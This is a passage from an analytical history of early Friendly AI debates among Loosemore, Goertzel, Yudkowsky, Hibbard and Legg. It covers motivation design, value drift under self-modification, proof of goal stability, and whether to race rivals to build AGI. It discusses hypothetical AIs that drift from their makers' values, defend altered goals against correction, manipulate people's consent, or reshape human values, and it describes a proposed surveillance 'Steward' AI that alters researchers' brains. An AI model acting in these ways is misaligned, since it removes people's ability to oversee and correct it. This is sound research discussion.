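3. It sees that the possible motives fall into two classes. "Divergent" motives, among them murder, paperclips and complete amorality, carry a risk that it will sooner or later destroy all sentient life. A "convergent" motive, compassion for sentient beings, limits its later experiments and removes most of that risk.
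4. It knows that its own thoughts and feelings came from the sentient beings who preceded it, so it sides with them and installs compassion.
5. To be consistent, it shuts down rival AIs until it can redesign their motives too.

Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Institute, had already objected to the idea behind the second step. In a passage Loosemore quoted, Atkins wrote that desires come from a particular goal system, and asked where exactly in the running of its software an AI that wants only paperclips would decide to override that goal. Loosemore called the paperclip machine a red herring because it had no self-knowledge. To show what self-knowledge could do, he described losing patience with his son under stress, shouting at him and regretting it later. He said that, given the choice, he would switch off his anger permanently. He held that this wish came from "pure self-knowledge", not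 from a new motive.

The example supports Atkins. Loosemore regretted shouting because he already loved his son. He knew what to change because he understood his anger, but he wanted to change it because of that love. A father who understood his own anger equally well but cared nothing for his son would have no reason to get rid of it.

Loosemore stressed that the curious machine has no such affection, nor any feelings either way. His comparison with mathematics gives it no basis for choosing between motives. The series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2, while 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit, but that difference is no reason to prefer either one. Similarly, a machine can recognise that some motives endanger sentient life and still have no reason to care. Curiosity might give it a reason, since living minds are interesting, but might equally lead it to take them apart.

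Loosemore claimed only that the machine would be "slightly inclined" towards compassion, and said this was not a law of nature. He also called the moment of choice the hinge point in the history of the solar system. By the fifth step, the first AI has settled the matter for every other AI. Loosemore therefore described a first try that could not be repeated, much as the Institute did, and relied on a slight inclination for it to succeed.

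Builders could improve the odds by installing compassion themselves. But Loosemore had argued that a machine that understands its violent motives can switch them off. If so, it could also switch off compassion. To answer Atkins's objection, he had to show that understanding would lead a machine to remove bad motives but keep good ones. The question came up again a year later, when an SL4 member asked what goal an "infinitely plastic mind" might adopt after it had learned everything it wanted to know. *Re: What would an AGI be interested in?* (2006) replied that the question attributed human psychology to a machine.

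### Testing motives in virtual worlds

Loosemore wanted a machine's motivational and emotional system to be distinct from its goal stack, the list of things it is currently trying to do. By October 2005 he was proposing that researchers put different motivational and emotional systems into small artificial minds and let the minds interact in simple virtual worlds. The researchers could observe whether the minds stayed stable, how they cooperated and how they reacted to threats, and perhaps follow their thoughts. Loosemore suspected that human aggression came from a separate system "tacked on underneath" the intellect, in which case builders could leave it out.

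Michael Wilson, another member of the list, answered Loosemore on 24 October in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*. Wilson (2005) said that the experiments did not sound unreasonable and resembled what Goertzel had long favoured, but he thought them "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic" as a route to a Friendly machine. He considered it an open question how far the human brain separates motives from intellect. Even if the separation was clean, someone would still have to design a motivational system that was both stable and Friendly, and Wilson thought that attempting this by trial and error would probably kill everyone. He added that research on systematic errors in human judgement made humanlike minds a bad starting point, and that a mind that was only nearly human would lose whatever safety there was in copying people.

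Loosemore imagined software that would let a researcher who wasn't a hacker build 100 designs, give them all the same data and compare the results within a week. Wilson doubted that people could invent designs that fast. A hundred designs in a week would have to be very simple or very similar, so the search would be too coarse to find a good mind or too slow to cover the possibilities. Lenat had tried hundreds of hand-written rules in Eurisko without reaching general intelligence.

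Wilson questioned, on grounds of speed, whether the programme would succeed, and he also questioned whether success would be safe. Small minds in a simple virtual world could hardly kill anyone. The danger would begin when researchers moved a motivational system that had behaved well there into a much more capable machine, which would have options that no test had included. This difficulty of generalising was Wilson's better point, though he mentioned it only briefly.

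Loosemore replied that the Institute had no workable theory of Friendly AI, only "armchair speculation". Wilson conceded that he had no such theory and was not working on one. He compared the Institute's work to theoretical physics, where a finished theory follows years of preliminary ones, and said he could see the Institute making steady progress. Loosemore's complaint was fair, since Yudkowsky soon disowned almost all of CFAI's proposals, but it gave no reason to trust Loosemore's own design.

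### Why many weak constraints might be stable

Loosemore described his alternative more fully after the main dispute had ended. *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (Loosemore 2011), a message sent to another mailing list in February 2011, describes thinking as the work of many small agents, meaning simple active elements rather than whole minds. In this account, the agents join together in working memory to form "molecules" that represent what the mind knows. The molecules change constantly, but the agents always move towards more stable arrangements. Motivation is another diffuse collection of agents, which pushes the thinking system to want certain things and to seek them in ways that fit its constraints.

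In a machine that judges each plan against a large number of constraints at once, each constraint has only a little influence, and no single goal determines the decision. Suppose a thousand constraints each count one point for or against a plan to drug everyone into contentment. If 50 count for the plan and 950 against, it scores −900. If damage reversed 20 of the opposing constraints, the score would rise only to −860, and the machine would still reject the plan. In a machine with one supergoal, a single mistake in that goal could reverse the decision.

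Loosemore also thought that constraints of this kind would handle cases nobody had foreseen. If builders want a machine to give people choices without forcing them, they might forget to mention psychological manipulation. A list of rules might then permit it, since it can be done with words alone. Loosemore's system would link manipulation to deliberate deception, deception to harm, and harm to unfriendliness, so the machine would treat manipulation as a kind of force. This is a better reply to Yudkowsky's tank story than an appeal to greater intelligence, because the machine relies on many features of a case instead of one.

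But the same arithmetic would also make bad values stable. Suppose the builders had trained 600 of the thousand constraints on the mistaken idea that a contented face means a good life. The plan to drug everyone would then score +200, and reversing 20 of the constraints that favour it would lower the score only to +160. Using many weak constraints guards against scattered errors but does little about an error that a large fraction of them share. Bad values can be stable in humans too, since a cruel person may stay cruel for life. Loosemore's virtual worlds would have tested for stability, whereas Wilson had asked for a system that was both stable and Friendly.

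Yudkowsky had given Goertzel a related warning in 2002. In *Re: supergoal stability*, he objected to thinking of a Friendly AI as a nonlinear dynamic system, because such metaphors lead people to expect behaviour that is not automatic. Omohundro's talk raises a further problem for Loosemore. In the Self-Aware Systems text, Omohundro argued that self-improvement turns every kind of starting design, including neural networks, into a rational economic agent. If so, a machine that began with a thousand weak constraints might rewrite itself into something much more like the single-minded maximiser Loosemore wanted to avoid. Loosemore had reason to doubt this, since a machine whose constraints opposed such a change would not be motivated to make it, but he had no running system to demonstrate the point.

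### The charge of incoherence

By 2014 Loosemore had turned his objection to single-goal designs into an argument that the disasters people feared from them could hardly happen. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014) takes its title from an AI that is told to make people happy and puts them all on a drug. Loosemore called such scenarios logically incoherent. In his view, an AI so confused about the meaning of its instructions would never have become powerful. He also thought that if builders attempted such a design, the machine would immediately detect the fault. In an essay version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he wrote that it would then modify itself to become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

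Hibbard had made a similar charge about molecular smiley faces, and the same answer applies. Loosemore's nanny may believe both that its programmers wanted people to flourish and that its goal is to maximise a chemical signal. These beliefs conflict only if the machine also has the goal of doing what its programmers meant.

A machine that noticed a mismatch between its goal and its programmers' intention could resolve it by changing the goal to match the intention or by disregarding the intention. Either would make the machine more coherent, but the repair would make it safer only if it already regarded its goal as a fallible attempt to express something else. CFAI's causal validity semantics was a proposal for building that attitude into an AI, and Loosemore expected any workable AGI to have it. He could have supported this with a system whose stated goal differed from what its makers intended,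 and which followed their intention even when it was capable enough to ignore them.

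## Whether values would survive self-modification, and the demand for proof

A machine that starts with good goals also has to keep them while it rewrites itself. The Institute argued that it would, and Goertzel summarised the argument in the draft book section he posted to the SL4 list on 8 March 2002. In his summary, an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will judge any change to itself by whether the change serves that goal. The changes it chooses are therefore very likely to be Friendly, and each version will pass the goal on to the next.

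Goertzel thought the worry behind this design was very reasonable, and that Novamente could imitate the design. Novamente's goals did not form a strict hierarchy, but programmers could keep sending activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to treat its other goals as subgoals of that one. He doubted that the goal would stay the same as the system rewrote itself. In his May 2002 essay, he called this gradual change in the meaning of a machine's goals "value drift".

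### How a small error could grow

The objection in the March message runs as follows:

1. An AI modifies itself, intending to remain Friendly.
2. It makes a small error, and the new version is slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. Goertzel thought an error like this was almost inevitable at some point.
3. The new version plans the next change, and it uses the less accurate judgement to do so.
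4. The next change may damage the judgement further. Goertzel asked how likely it was that the AI would become less and less Friendly in this way.

Small errors could add up over many rewrites, as some invented numbers show. If each rewrite keeps 99% of the goal's meaning, about 37% is left after 100 rewrites. If each keeps 99.9%, about 90% is left after 100 rewrites and about 37% after 1,000. CFAI gives an example of an alarm that counts self-improvements, in which 1,000 a day is normal.

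This calculation assumes that the AI never recovers what it loses. If each rewrite lowers accuracy by one percentage point but the AI then repairs half of its total shortfall, the shortfall never exceeds two points, however many rewrites follow. Goertzel understood Yudkowsky to expect an outcome at least this favourable, because an AI clever enough to plan its own redesign would make too few errors of inference for its idea of Friendliness to drift.

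Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about this again in May. Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, where informal arguments about stability had been popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. He suspected that the real study of goal stability would begin only when people could experiment with AIs of about chimpanzee intelligence. Yudkowsky replied on 3 May that anyone who saw a mind improving itself as "randomly drifting" was overlooking the forces that made it more than that. A Friendly AI, he argued, would understand philosophy and make choices about what to become.

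CFAI gave the AI a reason to repair its goals, since the AI would treat them as hypotheses about something outside itself. But the AI would have to make the repairs with its own judgement, which the error in step 2 has damaged. An AI can correct a false belief about Friendliness by looking at the evidence, but if it has become worse at weighing evidence, it may not see anything to correct.

In Goertzel's second version of the objection, an AI's goal could change without any error. He held that every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. After a major rewrite, the Friendliness node could look the same, but changes in the nodes around it could have changed what the goal required. Suppose an AI believes that it may alter people's lives only with their consent. As it learns more psychology, it comes to count as consent whatever a person would agree to after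 the right series of conversations, so its rule now permits manipulation even though the wording is the same.

Goertzel considered giving the AI a further goal of keeping its concept of Friendliness from changing substantially. He thought that even a superhuman Novamente probably could not preserve the concept's full meaning through large changes. It might eventually invent a way to do so, but by then its idea of Friendliness might already have drifted from its programmers'. A completely fixed concept would also be undesirable, since an AI that learns something new about pain ought to change its idea of cruelty. Goertzel offered no test for distinguishing this kind of learning from drift.

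### Checking each version against a fixed original

If a hundred metre sticks are each copied from the one before, the last may be noticeably too short. Copying every stick from the same master avoids this, because the errors no longer add up. An AI could likewise compare each planned version with the original instead of the latest one. If it rejected any version that kept less than 99% of the original meaning, the hundredth version would still keep at least 99%, compared with 37% in the first calculation.

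It is hard to find anything that can make the comparison. If the current AI makes it, a change in its concepts will also change how it interprets the original. A stored copy of the first version would not have this problem, but it would be far less intelligent than the designs it was inspecting and might not understand them. It could still ask questions and compare behaviour in familiar cases, but those are the cases in which a machine whose values have drifted is most likely to behave as expected.

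A formal standard would avoid both problems. Schmidhuber (2005) described the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a reward-seeking system that can rewrite all of its own software. It may do so only after its proof searcher has proved that the rewrite is useful according to a formalised utility function, which is a mathematical statement of what the machine is to maximise. A slightly mistaken version of the machine therefore cannot approve a rewrite on its own judgment alone. But somebody has to write the utility function first, and the proofs do not check whether it expresses what people meant. If it rewards the wrong thing, the machine will preserve the mistake.

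Goertzel (2008) returned to the subject six years after his first message with *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, a speculative paper that treated self-modification as the repeated application of a mathematical mapping. He now thought it plausible that a machine could preserve important goals that people wanted it to have, but he warned that he had proved nothing and had not settled how severe drift would be in practice.

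One idea in the paper was to give the machine an extra goal of keeping its existing goals. This might help if the machine was likely to face situations where abandoning them wrongly seemed good. A reader, Nick Tarleton, objected that if programmers could foresee such situations, a machine at least as intelligent could too, and it could be more careful. The extra goal would also compete with the original one, because the machine would defend its goals with resources it could have used to help people. However, being more careful only helps if the machine recognises the danger, and goal drift is dangerous mainly because the machine does not notice it.

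Sixteen years later, Goertzel (2024) still treated the problem as open. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, he looked for ways to let a machine improve itself in unforeseen ways while preserving certain critical features. As the title indicates, he was willing to settle for goals that change in a moderated way.

### Contact with Friendly humans

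Goertzel's own remedy in 2002 was to have an advanced Novamente live among Friendly humans, which he thought would make it more likely to keep a humanlike idea of Friendliness. He noted that people tend to keep the same definitions of concepts as the people they often talk to, and regarded this as a key part of culture. He thought it quite possible that nothing else would work, but said the remedy was "not a demonstrable panacea".

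The remedy is plausible for a machine of roughly human ability. If it starts to use "consent" in an odd way, the people around it will object, and it needs their cooperation. Human contact also gives the machine an outside standard, which it would lack if it made the comparison alone.

Contact with people becomes a much less reliable check on the machine's values once it is more capable than they are. A machine that makes 1,000 changes a day cannot discuss each one with people, and they would not understand many of them. The machine may also change people's values. Suppose its moral opinions drift ten points from those of its human friends on some scale. If both sides move five points, they meet in the middle. But if the machine is so persuasive that the people move nine points and it moves one, they will agree again and contact will seem to be working, although the machine has kept nearly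 all of its drift and the people now share it.

Goertzel and Pitt developed the remedy in 2012. They wanted the early stages of self-improvement to be fairly slow and to involve many people, which they described as almost the opposite of keeping an AI confined. The machine would need a strong built-in motivation to consult others before changing itself, which they accepted might slow its progress. But this motivation is itself a value and could drift like the others. Keeping it would also increasingly hold back a fast-improving machine.

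Goertzel and Pitt also suggested a community of AGIs with similar ethics, whose members could correct one that went wrong. Other AGIs could keep up with it in a way that humans could not. They acknowledged that the community would give no protection if one member rapidly became far more powerful than the rest while its ethics changed. The members could also drift together, as human cultures do, each confirming the others' new definitions.

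Hibbard (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, argued that a machine rewarded for everyone's happiness would inherit human values, so its values could change only as people's did. He agreed that nobody could prove the reward itself would never drift, but he suggested asking any sane mother whether she would modify her brain to stop loving her children.

A mother would refuse that change because she can see what it would do. Goertzel worried about changes whose effect on its values the machine does not see. The same mother might accept a treatment that improved her concentration, and then another, without knowing that each made her slightly less attentive to her children.

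Hibbard was replying to a different objection from Yudkowsky, that a simple reinforcement system "flash-freezes itself the moment it becomes capable of self-modification". Like the AI with three supergoals in CFAI, it would protect its current goals, in this case by removing the parts that let rewards change them. Hibbard answered that reinforcement learning was fundamental to intelligence and that no mind could do without it while the world remained unpredictable. He also found it interesting that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection, that values might drift.

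Yet a machine could have both problems, blocking every deliberate change to its goals while failing to notice accidental ones. It would then defend whatever its goals had become, even against people trying to restore the original ones. The Institute wanted a design that accepted corrections from its makers but was otherwise stable "even given full self-modification", as Yudkowsky put it in the same exchange.

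### What Yudkowsky wanted to prove

By 2004 Yudkowsky was trying to get this stability through mathematical proof. *Re: A conversation on Friendliness* (2004), a message to SL4, reproduces a chat in which he explained the idea to someone named James. The designer precisely specifies an invariant, a property that stays the same through every change, and then builds a process that obeys it by deduction. The process can create new versions of itself only if they provably obey the invariant too.

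Deduction matters because small risks add up when a system repeatedly rewrites itself. A valid proof that every permitted change preserves the invariant covers the thousandth change as well as the first.

Yudkowsky said that proof could cover only things the AI controls with near certainty, such as its own transistors, and not events in the outside world. For example, it might be possible to prove that an AI would keep trying to prevent casualties from an earthquake, but not that it would succeed. For unreliable components, designers could use redundancy to make failure extremely improbable.

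Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, then defined Friendliness itself as an invariant that one can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys. The AI would check its own code against it. He divided the work into four problems:

1. Describe a class of invariants that a self-improving system could provably obey.
2. Given one of these invariants, design a system that proves it will follow it. The proof might rest on an assumption, such as the consistency of ordinary arithmetic.
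3. Find a formal way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and to verify the translation.
4. Intend something good.

He used AIXI to explain why the first two were not enough. Someone might build a self-improving version that provably always maximised its "reward channel". The machine might reinterpret the channel as a counter in its own memory and keep increasing the number. Its behaviour would still satisfy the theorem, but the designer would have "proved something unhelpful".

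In the 2004 chat he had made a similar point with smiley faces, the example he later used against Hibbard. The same invariant that leads a young AI to please people leads the improved AI to make smiley faces instead. This is close to Goertzel's point about labels. The formal goal stays the same, but it selects something different because the AI's abilities and its picture of the world have changed. Proof can therefore answer Goertzel's first objection, about accumulating errors, but it leaves much of his second objection unanswered.

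Yudkowsky hoped to deal with this through a formal version of CFAI's causal validity semantics, in which the AI searches for its makers' mistakes. He expected less confidence from this check than from the proof about the code, and suggested a figure of perhaps 90%. Near-perfect certainty about the code would not raise overall confidence above that figure, because the code could perfectly preserve a mistranslated goal. He wrote that he was still trying to work out how to do the check.

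### The builders' case against proof

On 15 June 2006 Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he did not think a proof of perpetual friendliness was possible, so making friendliness "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. He also found the demand for proof hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, because effective learning algorithms tend to use "outside-the-box mechanisms like genetic mutations and inspired, crazy ideas".

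The Gödel machine shows that the two can be combined in principle. A system can invent a change by any method, then adopt it only if it finds a proof that the change is useful. But it must reject every improvement it cannot prove useful, which may be most of them. A rival that accepts improvements on ordinary evidence could advance much faster.

Loosemore made a broader argument about mathematics on SL4 in the summer of 2006. He wrote that the problems mathematicians can solve exactly are a "pitiably small corner" of all possible systems, and that many of the others may be impossible to solve, not just difficult (messages collected in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*). However, a designer does not need to analyse all possible systems and can try to build one inside that corner, so Loosemore's objection succeeds only if no general intelligence can be built there. Loosemore believed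 that none could, as did Goertzel, who wrote in 2010 that builders would need systems with "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability".

Legg went furthest and tried to show that a proof of Friendliness was impossible. He published two posts in September 2006, "Friendly AI is bunk" on the 9th and "Unprovability of friendly AI" on the 15th. The blogger Artir later reported that Legg had thought he had a sketch of a proof but that it "wasn't solid" (Artir (2016), *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*). A commenter on Artir's post, jsevillamol, took the main argument to be that proving an AI both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, which Gödel's results on the limits of formal systems rule out.

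Jsevillamol answered that a designer could prove a theorem of the form "if this AGI is powerful, then it is safe" without proving that the AGI is powerful. Similarly, an engineer can show that a valve will hold at a given pressure without proving that the boiler will ever reach it. Artir also cited Legg's doctoral thesis, which proved that very powerful prediction algorithms exist but cannot be found through mathematical analysis. That result is separate from the 2006 sketch and concerns finding powerful algorithms, not whether someone who has one can prove anything about its goals.

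A property can be undecidable in general and still provable for a particular program. Under Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, no single procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A programmer can still prove that one particular program always sorts a list correctly, especially after writing it with the proof in mind. To rule out provable Friendliness, Legg would have needed to show that no sufficiently intelligent program can be proved Friendly. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008, he made the more modest objection that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss some important things.

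Goertzel and Pitt listed three challenges that might prove insurmountable, though they did not claim that a proof was impossible. The mathematics would probably require dramatic advances in several fields. Someone would have to formalise Friendliness, although moral philosophers had long failed to formalise human morality. A proof might also depend on the physical environment, which nobody can fully describe because physics still has no complete and consistent theory.

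The first of these is a forecast about difficulty. The second is the most serious, and Yudkowsky had already said much the same in the 2004 chat, when he called humans "ad-hoc things" that were not mathematically well specified. He hoped to define the AI's goal by pointing to the contents of human minds instead of writing them down. Goertzel's own attempt to clarify Friendliness in 2006 named three core values, joy, growth and freedom, which are hard to state as theorems even for people who agree with them. Yudkowsky's plan to restrict proof to the AI's own workings avoids much of the third, but such a proof would show nothing directly about what happens to people.

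The Institute later found another obstacle in its own programme. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe, and the successor will act only when it has proved its action safe. To approve the successor, the AI needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the AI must show that its own proofs are reliable, and Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot do so in general. The AI could trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation would need a weaker system than the last. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post on the Institute's work, one commenter defended research on this problem but conceded that its value for building a Friendly AI was "neither obvious nor certain".

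### If nobody can prove Friendliness

None of this shows that the danger is smaller. None of the first four premises of the first-try requirement concerns proof. If a machine can escape correction and its earlier good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave later, then discovering that nobody can prove its goals stable gives the people who intend to switch it on more reason to worry.

The builders' arguments do threaten the standard the Institute adopted after 2002. Premise 5 requires an adequate theory, and in 2001 Yudkowsky did not think adequacy required proof. Jsevillamol pointed out that nobody has proved that a laptop will not burst into flames, yet people use laptops with great confidence, and that similar confidence in an AGI would be impressive. Artir replied that engineers get such confidence in a bridge by calculating the load and designing for perhaps one and a half times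 that. He thought this would be harder with a machine that can understand its own safety margin and decide to remove it.

A theory without proof would also have to keep the AI's goals intact through repeated rewriting, which is possible if the AI becomes more reliable as it improves. Suppose the first rewrite has a 1% chance of ruining the goals and each later rewrite has half the chance of the one before. The total risk then stays below 2%, even over an unlimited number of rewrites. This is a more exact version of what Yudkowsky had expected in 2002. It works only if greater intelligence makes the AI more accurate about values in particular, and Goertzel had asked for a reason to believe that. An AI with a slightly wrong goal could also become ever more accurate at preserving that goal.

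The builders had a less demanding standard than proof in mind. Goertzel and Pitt hoped to make AGIs "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". A machine with a 75% chance of being Friendly would meet that description but leave a one-in-four chance of an error that nobody could repair. The impossibility of proof does not make those odds acceptable, so a builder who defends them has to argue that leaving the machine unbuilt would be worse.

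## Whether waiting for a theory was the greater danger

Goertzel had made an argument of this kind in his February 2004 essay *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. "Transcension" was his word for a fundamental change in life and mind that technology would bring about, quickly or slowly. He thought AGI would probably drive this change, but he also feared what people might do first with other inventions, such as genetic engineering and molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom. He wrote that destroying all life on Earth might become so easy that someone of moderate intelligence would actually do it.

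A person who believes this can accept that the first powerful AGI has to go right and still deny that its builders should wait for a theory. The case against waiting rested on three separate claims:

- Other technologies may cause a catastrophe first.
- Less careful projects may build AGI first.
- A theory of machine ethics can mature only alongside working systems.

Dangerous inventions and careless rivals are reasons to hurry. The claim about theory is a reason to build and study weak systems, but not to switch on a strong one. It also gives no reason to hurry, since a builder who accepted only that claim could spend fifty years on machines about as intelligent as mice.

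### The dangers Goertzel weighed against AGI

Goertzel considered six ways to keep people from destroying themselves with advanced technology.

| Response | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| Give up advanced technology | Very unlikely. Most people will not renounce things they find useful, and the few who do will not change its course. |
| Change culture so that fewer people want to destroy | Very unlikely. He thought violence and paranoia had biological roots that education could not remove. |
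| Put safeguards on each technology | Somewhat plausible, but it would take worldwide surveillance, and one technology that escaped control could kill everyone. |
| Alter human brains or genes | One of the better prospects, but hard to spread, because many people would refuse. |
| Let AGIs less destructive than people control the other technologies | One of the better prospects. A small group could build them even if most people had doubts. |
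| Build an AGI that does not improve itself, and have it police dangerous research | One of the better prospects. |

An AGI reduces the danger from nanotechnology only if its own goals are acceptable. Otherwise, building it brings catastrophe sooner. In 2008, Vladimir Nesov made this point to Legg in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, writing that acting before other risks arrive matters only to someone who can provide a better outcome. Goertzel's list is therefore a good argument for wanting a safe AGI soon, but a much weaker one for launching an AGI of unknown safety.

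How much risk seems acceptable also depends on what a builder wants to save. Goertzel proposed that a self-improving AGI should follow a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth, which meant maximising happiness, growth and choice. He had a strong personal bias in favour of humanity's survival, but did not know whether that survival was best in some more general sense. He thought continued Voluntary Joyous Growth in the universe mattered more than whether the human race lasted for millions of years. The Institute saw the end of humanity as close to a total loss, so it would find the same risk less acceptable.

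### Who would steer

Goertzel saw two serious options and gave them joking names. "AI Buddha" would follow Voluntary Joyous Growth and improve itself without limit. He preferred this option, although he thought it was riskier. "AI Big Brother", also called the Singularity Steward, would be somewhat cleverer than people and would try to keep human life much as it was, but with less disease and hunger.

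The Steward would search surveillance data for anyone developing dangerous technology. It might scan brains around the world for thoughts about self-modifying AI and, in extreme cases, alter the brains of researchers determined to launch such an AI. It would study the same technologies very slowly with selected scientists, and would go further only if it and the vast majority of people agreed.

Goertzel disliked the idea of postponing a self-improving AGI, but thought it might be the best choice if nobody could soon develop a confident theory of what repeated self-improvement would do to it. This puts him closer to premise 5 than his reputation suggests.

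The Steward would be a first try too. Goertzel thought it would be much easier to build because it only had to stay the same. But it would also keep its mistakes, and a machine that can rewrite its critics' minds would be hard to correct. He suggested making it depend on people for its survival, which would help only if they could still decide to withdraw their support. Its builders would therefore need much of the theory that the Steward was supposed to make unnecessary.

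He also expected that some power bloc would build a Steward to serve its own interests. To avoid this, either the world's politics would have to become more rational, or a small, well-intentioned group would have to build the Steward first. He hoped that a "Global Brain Mindplex", an AGI that combined everyone's thoughts into better ones, might prevent that outcome and also improve human institutions. He left open how anyone would build the Mindplex.

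Goertzel thought a launch was more likely to succeed with more public support, and that promising to let everyone go on living on Earth as before would win support. But he doubted anyone could guarantee this. Researchers could lie about it, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or launch against most people's will. He chose persuasion because he valued choice. He was unsure about leaving the decision to the kind of democratic process Hibbard wanted, and he opposed leaving it to one person or a tiny team.

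This fits badly with his argument for building AGI rather than altering human brains, which was that a small group could build AGI whatever everyone else thought. Persuading most of humanity would also take a long time, and his fears about other technologies implied that there might not be much time left.

His practical plan had five steps:

1. Research AI below the human level, along with the other technologies, as "rapidly, intensely and carefully as possible".
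2. Present the results to the public and help people understand them.
3. If self-modifying AGI then seems too dangerous, build a Steward and continue very slowly.
4. If its dangers seem acceptable compared with the others, build AGIs as fast as possible and teach them good values.
5. In either case, hope for the best.

The plan requires a decision after weak machines are built and before strong ones are, which makes it much more cautious than building AGI at once. But the decision would rest on experiments with systems that could not yet escape control, and Goertzel conceded that such experiments would have limited value because a Transcension would make earlier expectations obsolete.

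### The argument from rival projects

Eight years later, Goertzel and Pitt were still advising people to "develop advanced AGI sooner not later". They feared that better technical infrastructure would eventually let people who cared little about ethics build AGI by brute force. In 2001 Yudkowsky had also worried about growing computing power, but he took it as a reason to hurry with the theory, while Goertzel and Pitt wanted to hurry with the AGI as well.

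They also wanted AGI software and ethical theory to advance together at a measured pace. The two recommendations conflict if the theory falls behind, because keeping them together would then mean slowing the software, and a builder who fears rivals has a reason not to slow down.

Waiting is much safer if everyone else waits too, but Goertzel and Pitt did not think governments could make everyone wait. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinced the public that human-level AGI was near. Until then, officials would have no clear way to separate AGI research from ordinary, useful AI. Afterwards, some countries would press ahead for the benefits, and foreign governments would find a secret AI programme harder to detect than a nuclear test. A failed ban might leave the work to countries less concerned with safety.

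OpenCog complicates this argument because it was open source, and a project that hurries to stay ahead of careless rivals also helps them if it publishes its code. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that a malicious group could copy an open project, but noted that terrorists had so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print. This gives some reassurance about terrorists but very little about a capable company that is merely careless, the kind of rival their advice was meant to forestall.

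Legg made the argument about rivals more bluntly in the 2008 comments. He expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build. Because the Institute was one small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, he thought it would probably not be first and its work would probably not matter. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought worrying about AGI safety was "nuts". He preferred a first machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety.

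Yudkowsky had already tried to answer this in his essay. He wrote that AGI researchers can easily imagine a headline announcing that someone has beaten them, but the possibility that their own mistake will kill six billion people is not real to them in the same way. He admitted that he used to make the argument about rivals himself, but had since realised that he was "not being graded on a curve" and that the best project available could still kill everyone.

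Yudkowsky's account of the researchers' psychology does not refute Legg, since a person frightened of rivals may still be right about them. His remark about grading is a better answer, because if every project is almost certain to fail, it hardly matters which finishes first. But Legg did not think the odds were that uniform, and Yudkowsky had not shown that they were.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, allowed that the reasoning for cutting precautions to beat a more reckless competitor was "not wrong", but said people can apply it in a biased way. Builders who have promised investors a return in five years have an obvious motive to exaggerate the threat from rivals, while an institute that raises money for theory has a motive to play it down.

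### Where the Institute parted from Goertzel

The Institute had never opposed moving quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. In October 2000, a few months after the Institute's founding, its co-founder Brian Atkins told a critic that the Institute should be the least of the critic's worries, because it had no plans to use evolutionary programming and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis was just waiting for faster processors.

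That same month, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to expect a Friendly AI that would grow slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. Goertzel could have agreed to overdesign without changing his forecast. But overdesign takes time, and how much time a builder can spend on it depends on who else is building AGI.

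The Institute stated its policy three months after Goertzel's essay. In *The SIAI Voice*, his first bulletin as executive director, Emerson (2004) said that anyone who wanted to accelerate the singularity should accelerate AI. But the Institute would not start a project with "a major potential for existential risk" until someone had proved that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. Its AI design was nearly finished, while the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. The Institute was already recruiting programmers, had two confirmed team members, and was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky.

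Both sides wanted AGI, and both wanted to make a decision before running a machine that could take off, but they differed over when to decide and by what standard. The Institute wanted to understand Friendliness well enough to prove a good result before it began the project. Goertzel wanted to build weaker systems first, learn from them, and then ask whether the remaining danger was acceptable compared with the alternatives. A machine with a 40% chance of causing disaster could pass his test if not building it carried a 60% chance, but it could not meet the Institute's demand for proof.

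Their values were not the main obstacle. On SL4 that February, Goertzel called the ethics of Friendly AI "reasonably good", though he wanted more general principles underneath it. In 2012, Muehlhauser listed several beliefs he shared with Goertzel, including that powerful technologies could destroy humanity and that people were unlikely to halt progress voluntarily.

The two sides also worked together for a time. In 2008 Goertzel was the Institute's director of research, and the Institute was supporting OpenCog, a project he had recently started with parts of Novamente. This support did not commit the Institute to his view of when a more capable system would be safe to run, because OpenCog was nowhere near being able to take off. That September, Yudkowsky published his attack on builders who would not stop.

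Goertzel also commented on that essay, saying he was glad that some people were working on theory and others on practice. He suggested that if a project such as OpenCog made a breakthrough, theorists like Yudkowsky would be well placed to guide what came next. On this view, builders could go ahead while the theory was still being developed.

In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never held out much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" on the verge of destroying the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. If he was right, the theory would help only a project that had taken it seriously from early on. This strengthens Legg's objection, because a finished theory would be of little use if the wrong people were ahead.

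### Launching now or later

This example uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. Suppose a builder could launch an AGI now with a 30% chance of a good outcome, or spend ten years on theory first. During those years a careless rival might launch first, and the chance of a good outcome would then be 10%. The table gives the overall chance of a good outcome if the builder waits.

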